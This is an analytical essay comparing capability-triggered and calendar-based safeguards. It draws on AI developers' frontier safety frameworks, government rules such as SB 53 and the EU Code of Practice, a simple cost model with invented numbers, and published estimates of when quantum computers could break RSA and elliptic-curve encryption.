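Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since Karnofsky described them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but the company was still applying it in September. Google DeepMind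 published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and revised it twice in 2025.

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic gives the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. If Anthropic's justification for going ahead is largely that other developers pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve.

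At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind also relies on internal councils. Outsiders have a limited role in these decisions. Anthropic, for instance, must get an outside review of its risk report if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers its most capable class of model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer can publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

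The companies have moved away from fixed testing intervals. Anthropic originally tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months of other improvements. It extended the three months to six in 2024 because the shorter cycle had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, with test results for each model the report covers, but doesn't fix how often the tests must happen. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

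OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safety reviews before each stage of a model's development and use. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training on a finished model). Reviews tied to a company's own milestones fit the pace of its work better than calendar reviews do, but they can miss a capability that appears between milestones.

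### What has to follow

OpenAI uses two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had warned on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule this out. A trigger can therefore take effect on suspicion, weeks before the developer is confident that a model has reached the level.

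It is less clear how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't generally state how certain it must be that its safeguards work. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism seems fair, since a company that promises adequate protections has a good deal of leeway if it also decides what is adequate.

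Google DeepMind's first framework was looser still, naming capability levels but leaving the company to choose the protections case by case. If a model reached a warning level too early, Google could pause it or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. A September 2025 revision calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the company launches a model that has reached one of the levels.

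Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has changed most. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy or store a model past a threshold only with the required safeguards, much as Karnofsky had proposed. The current version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its present protections, which include filters, access controls and security measures. It calls on the industry to make a strong argument that such models won't significantly raise the risk of catastrophic harm by small groups, but says it cannot commit unilaterally to following all its recommendations for the industry.

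Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both apply only to models that could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not promise to. This nearly reverses Karnofsky's escape clause, under which developers would delay unless a rival forced them to proceed.

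The company's reason is that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI has a milder version of the same exception. The news article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its own safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

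OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that before making an adjustment, it would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Companies can also revise the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met when the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In July it specified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

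### What governments have adopted

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks of this kind. According to the text quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, monitors how close its models are to those thresholds, and explains how it will keep the risks below them. In the extreme, it must not develop or deploy a model if it cannot do so. The Seoul commitments include most of Karnofsky's design, but no means of enforcement. Their thresholds are also based on risk instead of capability, so a very capable model could stay below a threshold if its safeguards were good enough. The companies had a fixed deadline for writing their triggers, because they had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

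California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, made part of this compulsory. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, what protections they apply and how they secure unreleased model weights. They must also follow it, or the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can change or even weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

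The European Union's Code of Practice, also from 2025, is more demanding and gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities, decide in advance what risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if a model meets that standard. They also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far, so Karnofsky's planning forecast becomes part of the framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

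SB 53 and the EU rules specify how much computing brings a model within their scope, but not which dangerous capability triggers the protections. California's threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. These thresholds are easier to check than a capability. California also defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but it leaves developers to decide which capabilities could cause one.

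OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

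## How much warning does each design need?

An organisation can replace its encryption on schedule and still lose secrets. Suppose the replacement takes five years and the organisation's files have to stay secret for ten. A file that it sends under the old encryption on the last day of the replacement has to stay secret until year fifteen. If a CRQC arrives in year twelve, anyone who recorded the file can read it three years too early.

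The cryptographer Michele Mosca is known for a rule of thumb that captures this problem, which he discussed in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015). According to *Mosca's inequality*, there is exposure if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the response time and z is the number of years until a CRQC exists. In the example, x is 10, y is 5 and z is 12.

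Organisations are supposed to know x, but it can be hard to determine. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that it is hard to make sure every secret in a file or connection will lose its value within three years.

A long response time can justify starting before anyone agrees on when a CRQC will arrive, as Deen (2026) argues in *Two Clocks*, a briefing from the security vendor Arqit. He uses the same ten years of secrecy and five years of work, so the organisation has a problem if a CRQC arrives at any time in the next fifteen years. He claims that this covers "the entire credible expert range", but NIST lists some estimates of more than 30 years. Someone therefore still has to judge how likely the CRQC is to arrive within those fifteen years, although some people argue that an organisation can apply the inequality without forecasting z at all.

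### How soon do experts expect a CRQC?

The best-known estimates come from a yearly survey by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies risks to the financial sector. The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, polled 26 experts. On average, they gave a CRQC a 28 to 49% chance of arriving within ten years and a 51 to 70% chance within fifteen.

With these figures, Mosca's inequality gives a probability of exposure. If an organisation starts now and its x and y add up to ten years, the probability is 28 to 49%. If they add up to fifteen years, it is 51 to 70%.

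The experts disagree widely. Ivezic (2026), in a review that shares the survey's title, reports that seven of the 26 experts put the ten-year chance at 5% or less, while six put it above 70%. The experts chose from broad bands, and the middle one runs from 30 to 70%, so the average depends heavily on how the authors interpret each answer. Under the interpretation more optimistic about quantum computers, the average ten-year figure rose from 34% in 2024 to 49% in 2025. The number of respondents fell from 32 to 26 over the same period, and Ivezic warns that two or three people choosing a different band could move the average noticeably.

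He also notes that none of the respondents was based in China, and that they estimated only when a machine would break a 2,048-bit RSA key within 24 hours. Elliptic-curve cryptography should take a smaller machine to break, so it may be broken sooner. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) disclosed that Mosca and Piani both work for evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe products. That is a possible conflict of interest, though the answers come from outside experts, many of them at universities.

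Other methods give later dates. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, found that hardware models and expert surveys disagree by about a decade and centres its own estimate on the 2040s. The survey is still a reasonable source for a rough probability, but not a precise one.

### A simple model

Mosca's inequality describes a migration that starts now. Comparing this with a plan that waits for a warning requires a slightly larger model. The model below is original to this comparison and is meant to show which quantities matter, not to make forecasts.

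Start with the calendar mandate. The defender finishes the protection at date D and pays its cost, C, whether or not the threat ever arrives. The mandate fails if the threat arrives before D. Call the probability of this F(D), and call the harm from a failure H. The expected total cost is then

C + H × F(D)

With a capability trigger, two things have to go right. Someone has to notice a warning and believe it, which happens with probability p. The warning time, L, also has to be at least as long as the response time, y. The trigger therefore succeeds with probability

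s = p × P(L ≥ y)

where P(L ≥ y) is the chance that a warning, once noticed, leaves enough time. Let q be the probability that the threat ever arrives. The defender pays for protection only if it does, but pays even when the warning comes too late, because it will still need the protection afterwards. The expected total cost is

q × C + H × q(1 − s)

Setting the two totals against each other, the calendar mandate is cheaper when

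C(1 − q) < H[q(1 − s) − F(D)]

The left side is the money a trigger saves by not protecting anyone against a threat that never arrives. The right side is the extra harm from relying on warnings. If that extra harm is zero or negative, the trigger is better whatever protection costs, because it is cheaper and no more harmful.

A calendar mandate therefore needs no warning, but it works only if the threat arrives after the work is finished. A trigger can protect against an earlier arrival if the warning comes at least y years beforehand. Leaving aside the cost of protection, a trigger prevents as much harm as a calendar mandate only if the chance of that much warning, s, is at least 1 − F(D)/q. If the threat is certain to arrive eventually and has a 40% chance of arriving before the date, the trigger has to work at least 60% of the time.

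### Three cases with invented numbers

The inputs below are invented. The 0.40 for encryption is near the middle of the Global Risk Institute's ten-year range, so it roughly fits a deadline in the mid-2030s. The other figures are guesses.

| | Encryption | AI deployment safeguards | AI security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat arrives before the date, F(D) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Threat ever arrives, q | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
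| Someone notices a warning, p | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Warning is long enough, P(L ≥ y) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Trigger succeeds, s | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Chance of harm with a calendar mandate | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of harm with a trigger | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Calendar mandate is cheaper if | C is below 3.2H | never | C is below about 6.2H |

For encryption, the calendar mandate is better than the trigger unless protection costs more than 3.2 times the harm it would prevent. The trigger would have to succeed at least 56% of the time to prevent as much harm as the mandate. With these inputs, it could succeed at most 50% of the time, even if every warning came decades ahead, because half the time nobody notices a warning.

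But the encryption result depends heavily on q. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 60% chance that anyone will ever build a CRQC, but a 40% chance that it arrives before the date. The calendar mandate is then the better choice only if protection costs less than a fifth of the harm, because most of the danger falls before the deadline, when the mandate doesn't help, and the defender is more likely to pay for protection that does no good.

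The second case covers safeguards that an AI developer can have ready within months, such as better filters on a model's answers. Warnings usually leave enough time to prepare these safeguards, so the trigger fails only 27% of the time. The calendar mandate fails 60% of the time because AI capabilities may well arrive before its date.

If the safeguards take only a few months, however, a government could set a date six months away. If the threat had a 5% chance of arriving before then, the calendar mandate would be the better choice unless the safeguards cost more than about 4.3 times the harm. The case for a trigger therefore can't rest on short response times alone. It also depends on the drawbacks of adopting filters years early, since they cost money and block some legitimate questions for as long as they are in place. Developers may also not know which safeguards a model needs until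 they can see what it does.

The third case covers security strong enough to stop a capable attacker from stealing a model's weights, which is assumed to take years to build. The inputs are the same as in the second case, except that warnings are long enough only 5% of the time. This reverses the result. Both options usually fail, the trigger 91% of the time and the calendar mandate 60%, but the mandate is better unless security costs more than about 6.2 times the harm. A developer could reasonably choose a trigger for its filters and a date for its security, even though both protect against the same model.

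Using both designs for the same protection lowers the risk further, because harm then occurs only if the threat arrives before the date and the trigger fails. If these events are independent, the probability of harm is F(D)(1 − s), which is 32% for encryption, 17% for AI deployment safeguards and 58% for AI security. Even for AI deployment safeguards, where the trigger alone is clearly better than the date alone, adding the date would be worthwhile unless the safeguards cost more than about twice the harm.

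The two failures are probably not independent, though. The most likely cause of an early arrival is a sudden breakthrough, which would also shorten the warning. In the worst case, every CRQC that arrived before the date would come without usable warning. The combined chance of harm for encryption would then be 40%, the same as with the calendar mandate alone.

### Secrets that have to last

The encryption case above fits digital signatures best, because harvesting does not threaten them. Data that an adversary can record today is harder to protect. Anything sent just before the deadline has to stay secret for another x years, so the calendar mandate fails if a CRQC arrives before D + x, and its chance of failure rises from F(D) to F(D + x). A trigger also needs a longer warning, because the defender has to finish the work x years before the CRQC arrives. The test becomes L ≥ y + x.

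Both tests are versions of Mosca's inequality. The calendar version counts from today and replaces the response time with the time left until the deadline. The trigger version counts from the warning and replaces z with L.

Suppose the deadline is ten years away and the data has to stay secret for five years after that. The relevant figure from the Global Risk Institute's survey is then the one for fifteen years, so 0.60 is a fair replacement for 0.40. If the chance of a long enough warning also falls from 0.40 to 0.10, s drops to 0.05. The trigger would then fail about 86% of the time, compared with 60% for the calendar mandate.

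The calendar mandate is still the better choice, but only if protection costs less than about 2.6 times the harm, down from 3.2. Long-lived secrets make a trigger nearly useless, but they also make a distant deadline less valuable, because an adversary will already have much of the data by the time the CRQC arrives. Long-lived secrets are therefore mainly a reason to set an earlier deadline.

### What the model leaves out

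The model's biggest omission is that it assumes the defender cannot influence the threat's arrival, when an AI developer can pause its own work after a warning. If every developer with a comparable model paused for as long as the protections took to build, a warning would only have to be noticed, even if it didn't come years ahead. In the AI security case, s would rise from 0.04 to 0.80, and the trigger would fail 19% of the time instead of 91%. It would then beat the calendar mandate at any cost of protection, though the pause would have a cost of its own. The case for a date in AI security therefore depends largely on whether developers and their rivals would really pause.

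The model also leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to costs further in the future. Including it would favour the trigger. A defender that waits spends its money later, and some of the harm it risks is decades away, whereas a calendar mandate can fail only before its date.

In the model, a migration has no value until it is complete, but an agency that has moved its most sensitive systems by the time the CRQC arrives has avoided much of the harm. The model therefore understates the value of calendar mandates, provided that organisations do the important work first. It also somewhat understates the value of triggers, because a warning that comes two years too late for a full migration still leaves time to protect the most sensitive systems.

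Another simplification is that C stays the same however fast people work. Valsorda had planned to tell engineers to adopt post-quantum key exchange immediately but take their time over signatures. The new signatures are much larger, and designers built the existing protocols for small ones. He dropped that advice because finishing by 2029 instead of 2035 would leave too little time to redesign the protocols. An early date can therefore lead to a worse migration. A trigger that fires late could cause an even greater rush, because people would not have had years to prepare.

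A calendar mandate can also respond to warnings, because governments can revise their dates, as the White House did in 2026. Suppose an earlier deadline reduces the chance that a CRQC arrives before it from 40% to 10%. The change is worth making if the extra cost of hurrying is less than 30% of the harm a CRQC would cause by arriving before the deadline. But officials can also postpone a date when the work gets difficult.

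Finally, the model leaves out false alarms. A trigger can fire for a threat that never arrives, and a larger buffer makes this more likely. Each false alarm uses up some of the money that waiting was supposed to save.

### Is it worth waiting to learn more?

Economists have studied a similar choice for decades under the name *real options*. A company that can build a factory now or later has an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, and the company can't get its money back if the market turns out badly.

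McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a company should invest in a project whose cost and benefits keep changing. In their simulations, it was often better to wait until the benefits were twice the cost than to invest as soon as they exceeded it. In the model above, the closest thing to this value of waiting is C(1 − q), the money saved if the threat never comes.

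In this literature, a long construction time isn't in itself a reason to start sooner. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) studied projects that take time to complete and found that uncertainty held back spending even more when investors could change their plans along the way. A long response time favours an early start only because a defender who waits too long suffers the harm, whereas an investor mainly loses some profit.

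Environmental economists have tried to account for both kinds. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, explain that money sunk into a policy is a reason to act later or do less, while lasting environmental damage is a reason to act sooner or do more. Saphores and Carr studied a pollutant that builds up over time and found no simple answer when uncertainty was small. When it was large enough, the best policy was to cut emissions immediately, so more uncertainty is not always a reason to wait. These models deal with pollution, which accumulates gradually, so they can't be used to decide when to replace encryption or secure an AI model.

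In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when to work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He started with what he called nearsightedness. People understand a distant threat poorly, so they may work on the wrong problem or on something that others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

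But Ord also gave reasons to start some work early. Correcting a bad strategy, improving skills and recruiting people bring benefits for longer if they happen sooner. Some work also has to happen in sequence, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. He was least sure about this reason, because the examples he knew from business involved only a couple of years. Post-quantum migration, whose steps can take a decade or more, is a stronger example. On Ord's reasoning, the safest early steps are those that would help with many possible threats, such as finding out where an organisation uses cryptography or training people to test AI models.

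Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for putting more weight on early arrival in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared safety work for two scenarios, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it takes 20 to 70 years. Many people will have time to work on the later scenario, but only those already working can help with the earlier one. If each extra year of work adds less than the one before, a year spent on the neglected early scenario could be worth more than a year spent on the later one, even if early arrival is unlikely.

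His first model multiplies three ratios, for which he used the median guesses of researchers at the institute. They thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. They judged present work to be 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and expected the later scenario to receive 10 times as much work in total:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra unit of work on the early scenario is therefore worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario. This model assumes that work today does not lead to more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that early work attracts more people and the field keeps growing. The comparison then depends on how much work each scenario has already received, and the median guess was three times as much for the later one. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario is worth about one and a half times as much as work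 on the early one.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew only the weak conclusion that people should pay more attention to early arrival. He had between five and eight guesses for each ratio, all from one institute, and switching from one person's guesses to another's could reverse the answer. His reasoning assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, which fairly describes research into making AI models reliably refuse dangerous requests. The reasoning fits post-quantum migration less well, because engineers mostly know what they have to install, and the last vulnerable credential on a network can matter as much as the first.

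By 2026 Ord had also come to put more weight on early arrival. His 2014 essay relied on a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, leaving about 25 years to prepare. In *Broad Timelines*, his own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, not far from the old estimate but only twelve years away. He gives an 80% chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he could not rule out arrival within the next nine months. He recommends that governments hedge by preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify. He also warns against neglecting slower projects, such as new institutions and fields of research, which could be very valuable if AI takes longer.

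Ord rejects waiting until the date becomes clearer, because he thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are "upon us", when only the most "knee-jerk" responses would still be possible. In the model's terms, he expects L to be close to zero. If he is right, a trigger would fail for any protection that takes years to build, though it could still work for one that developers can switch on within days. But Ord is writing about AI powerful enough to take over the world or double the pace of science. Developers can test for narrower abilities, such as giving useful advice on weapons, and these may show up in evaluations some time before AI is that powerful.

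## Would the warning signs appear in time?

People who watch for a CRQC mostly compare the size of the quantum computer needed to break a common key with the size of the best one anybody has built. If the gap closed slowly and in public, a government could wait until it was small to start replacing its encryption, but the size needed can fall without anyone building anything.

That number is large because qubits are unreliable. On the hardware that most estimates assume, about one operation in a thousand fails, and an attack on a real key takes millions or billions of operations. Engineers use error correction, which encodes one reliable *logical qubit* in many *physical qubits*, often hundreds.

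### How the estimates fell

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key, a standard size, in eight hours. The paper assumed a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, a round of error correction every microsecond, and control electronics that react within ten microseconds. It described its results as ballpark figures. Earlier estimates, made under broadly similar assumptions, were a billion qubits in 2012 and 170 million earlier in 2019.

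Six years later, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, noisy qubits, kept the same four assumptions and got the number below one million. The attack would take longer, just under a week instead of eight hours. The saving came from three ideas, all of them about how to use the machine:

- A 2024 algorithm by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher works out an approximate answer from many small calculations, so the computer never has to hold a full 2,048-bit number. This cut the logical qubits from about 6,200 to about 1,400. The original version needed some 2 trillion of the most expensive operations, and Gidney got this down to 6.5 billion.
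- Logical qubits that are waiting their turn can be packed more tightly, at 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352.
- A cheaper way to prepare the special quantum states that the expensive operations use up frees more space.

The total is easy to check. There are 1,280 waiting qubits and 131 active ones, and the workspace takes another 170,352 physical qubits:

1,280 × 430 + 131 × 1,352 + 170,352 = 897,864

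Gidney rounded this up to a million to leave some slack.

Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* points out that the improvements in error correction that help with code-breaking also help with simulations in chemistry and materials science. A team working only on those simulations can therefore bring a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) closer, so anyone looking for warning signs has to follow much more than code-breaking papers.

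Two more papers appeared in March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, studied 256-bit elliptic-curve keys. These are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer can break them. The team estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, on the same kind of hardware that Gidney had assumed, could break such a key in 18 to 23 minutes. A machine that did the first half of the calculation in advance would need only 9 to 12 minutes once it had the key. The best previous estimate, for a machine that uses light, was about 9 million qubits.

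*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a different machine, which uses single atoms as qubits. Lasers can move the atoms, so any atom can interact with a distant one, which allows much denser error correction. The researchers, at Caltech and the start-up Oratomic, estimated that about 26,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in around ten days.

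A machine with the 10,000 qubits in the title would take a long time to break a key. Run times across the designs differ by a factor of roughly a hundred, and the slowest would need nearly three years for one key. The estimates also assume a round of error correction every millisecond, but recent experiments took several milliseconds per round. Andersen and Greplova (2026), in *What do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption*, urged readers to ask which encryption scheme and hardware the headline number refers to. They also noted that elliptic-curve cryptography is now more common on the internet than RSA, so its shorter keys matter a great deal.

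| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Run time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours | Fixed grid, 1-microsecond rounds |
| Gidney | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| Babbush and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Same |
| Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | About 26,000 | About 10 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond rounds |
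| Cain and colleagues | RSA, 2,048 bits | About 102,000 | About 97 days | Same as above |

Only the first two rows of the table are directly comparable, because the others change the key, the machine or both. Later estimates aren't always lower. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (May 2026) gives a higher number of atomic qubits than the table's last row.

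### A threshold that moves

Building a larger quantum computer takes years, but a better algorithm can immediately lower the number of qubits an attack requires. Suppose that in 2019 a government had decided to start migrating once anybody built a machine with 5 million qubits. That would have looked cautious, because 20 million were then thought necessary. By mid-2025, the government's threshold would have been at least five times what an attacker needed.

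The government could have lowered its threshold in response to Gidney's paper only because he published it. The Google team has since withheld some of its methods. It released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check that Google has a circuit of the stated size without seeing the circuit. Babbush and colleagues argue that estimates of the resources an attack needs should stay public, since people who overestimate those resources may wait too long, but that the details could now help attackers.

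Filippo Valsorda doubts that withholding the circuit will achieve much, because he expects others to rediscover and improve it before anyone has the hardware to run it. He may well be right. But if other researchers withhold their circuits, as Google did, and also withhold their estimates, defenders will be comparing real machines with an outdated requirement.

Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to reduce the qubit count by another factor of ten under the same assumptions. The lower estimates published in 2026 don't contradict him, because they are for a different key or a different assumed machine. But anyone who took his remark as a lower limit on the size of a CRQC would have been wrong within a year.

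### Why the owner might keep quiet

A state that built the first CRQC would have a strong reason to hide it. Its main use would be reading other countries' secrets, and those countries would stop using the old encryption as soon as they learned about the machine. *If the Quantum Canary Sings, It's Too Late*, an essay about the threat to Bitcoin, makes this argument and adds that a signature forged with a quantum computer looks exactly like a genuine one. A thief could steal a large sum and let everyone assume an ordinary hacker had taken the key. The essay's author sits on the board of Project Eleven, a quantum-security company, and so has an interest in early migration, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The same incentive for secrecy means that a reward for the first owner to come forward, which some Bitcoin users have proposed, might go unclaimed.

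Companies may also become more secretive. Babbush and colleagues expect research programmes to publish less as they get closer to large, commercially useful machines. They also think latecomers might catch up quickly, perhaps with stolen designs. In their view, the first sign of a CRQC could be an unexplained theft of cryptocurrency.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has compared the situation to nuclear fission, which physicists stopped discussing in public between 1939 and 1940. A sudden silence could then be a warning sign, but it would be hard to act on, because a company that stops publishing may only be protecting its patents or may have run into trouble.

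### Would a small key fall first?

A natural plan is to wait until a quantum computer breaks a small key and treat that as the alarm. Quantum computers have made little visible progress by this measure. Claburn reports in The Register that the computer scientist Peter Gutmann regards them as physics experiments and argues that they have never factored a number greater than 21 without cheating. Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet*, says that they haven't properly factored 21 either, more than twenty years after one factored 15.

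He explains this by counting the operations. Shor's algorithm multiplies by a series of fixed numbers and keeps only the remainders. For 15, the series can be 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and multiplying by 1 takes no work. For 21, it is 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, so every step takes work, and each multiplication is also harder to carry out. The circuit for 15 uses 21 two-qubit operations, and the one for 21 uses 2,405, about 115 times as many. A computation that long probably needs error correction, which could multiply the number of qubits by another hundred. The lack of progress from 15 to 21 is therefore weak evidence that the field is stuck.

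Once a machine has working error correction, however, larger keys become only moderately harder. The essay on Bitcoin illustrates this with elliptic curves. Ordinary computers have broken keys of about 117 bits. For them, every two extra bits double the work, which makes a 256-bit key about 2⁶⁹ times harder. For a quantum computer, the number of operations grows with the cube of the key's length:

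(256 / 117)³ ≈ 10.5

Breaking the keys that people actually use would take a machine with about 1,200 logical qubits, roughly twice the 550 or so needed to beat the record for ordinary computers, and the machine would have to run for about ten times as long. The essay concludes that the warning time might be months.

Smaller demonstrations would come earlier, but they are easy to dismiss because anyone who can find the answer on an ordinary computer can build it into the quantum circuit, deliberately or by accident. In 2026 a prize went to a team that claimed to have broken a 15-bit key, and Gidney objected that such a circuit can produce the right answer for the wrong reason.

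Babbush and colleagues make the stronger but less certain claim that even a 32-bit key might be broken only shortly before a 256-bit one, so a public demonstration could mean the migration had already failed. Their circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key, so a 256-bit key takes eight times as many qubits as a 32-bit key and, by the cube rule, 512 times as many operations. They assume that the builders will have solved the problems of scaling up before anyone attacks a 32-bit key. If the builders are still having trouble adding qubits then, the last eightfold increase could take years.

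For most organisations the difference hardly matters. Past cryptographic migrations took 10 to 20 years, according to NIST, so three years of warning would also be too short unless an organisation had nearly finished migrating when a small key was broken.

Gidney suggests watching for earlier signs: error correction that becomes more reliable as the machine grows, and solutions to specific engineering problems, such as replacing atoms that escape during a calculation. Some of these have already appeared. Cain and colleagues cite experiments that ran error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, held more than 6,000 atoms in place without computing with them, and continuously replaced lost ones. These signs may appear many years before a CRQC, but they don't show how many years remain.

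### Valsorda's argument and the sceptics

In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), published shortly after the two March papers, Valsorda argued that the people responsible for users' security should ask whether they can be sure that a CRQC will not exist by 2030. He thinks that asking whether one will exist by then, as people were doing, is the wrong question.

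Valsorda admits that he doesn't understand all the physics in the new papers, so he argues from what experts have said. Several had warned publicly that the danger might be close, and he argues that a non-expert who still puts the chance below 1% is claiming to know better than they do. Even if the likeliest outcome were no CRQC in anyone's lifetime, he says, users want better than even odds of being safe. In *Bitcoin and quantum computing*, Narula (2026) reports that a co-author of a recent Google paper would not bet against a 10% chance of a CRQC by 2030, which is far above Valsorda's 1% threshold.

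Valsorda answers the objection about factoring small numbers with another comparison from Aaronson. Asking when quantum computers will factor 35 is like asking in 1943 when the Manhattan Project would produce a small nuclear explosion. The project made its progress in preparations, with no series of steadily larger bombs to observe.

The argument is a persuasive reason not to wait for proof, but a weaker guide to how much to spend, because it leaves out the cost of acting. Many threats have more than a 1% chance of materialising by 2030, and nobody can treat all of them as emergencies. Gutmann (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *Two physics experiment questions*. He says security engineers have decades of data on the flaws that attackers actually use, and he would fix those first.

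Valsorda's test also applies to the replacement. Can anyone be sure that nobody will break post-quantum cryptography? Valsorda and the cryptographer Matthew Green have made a public bet on this, and the loser will give $5,000 to charity. According to daily.dev's *A long bet between Matthew Green and Filippo Valsorda*, the bet is on which will be broken first by the end of 2040, a leading post-quantum method for key establishment or a popular elliptic-curve one. Green bet that mathematicians will break the new method first, and Valsorda bet that quantum computers will break the old one first.

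For key establishment, engineers can use both methods at once, so an attacker has to break both. Valsorda no longer recommends this for signatures, because agreeing on how to combine them would take time he thinks nobody has. If he is wrong about the date, this haste will have left signatures less protected than they could have been.

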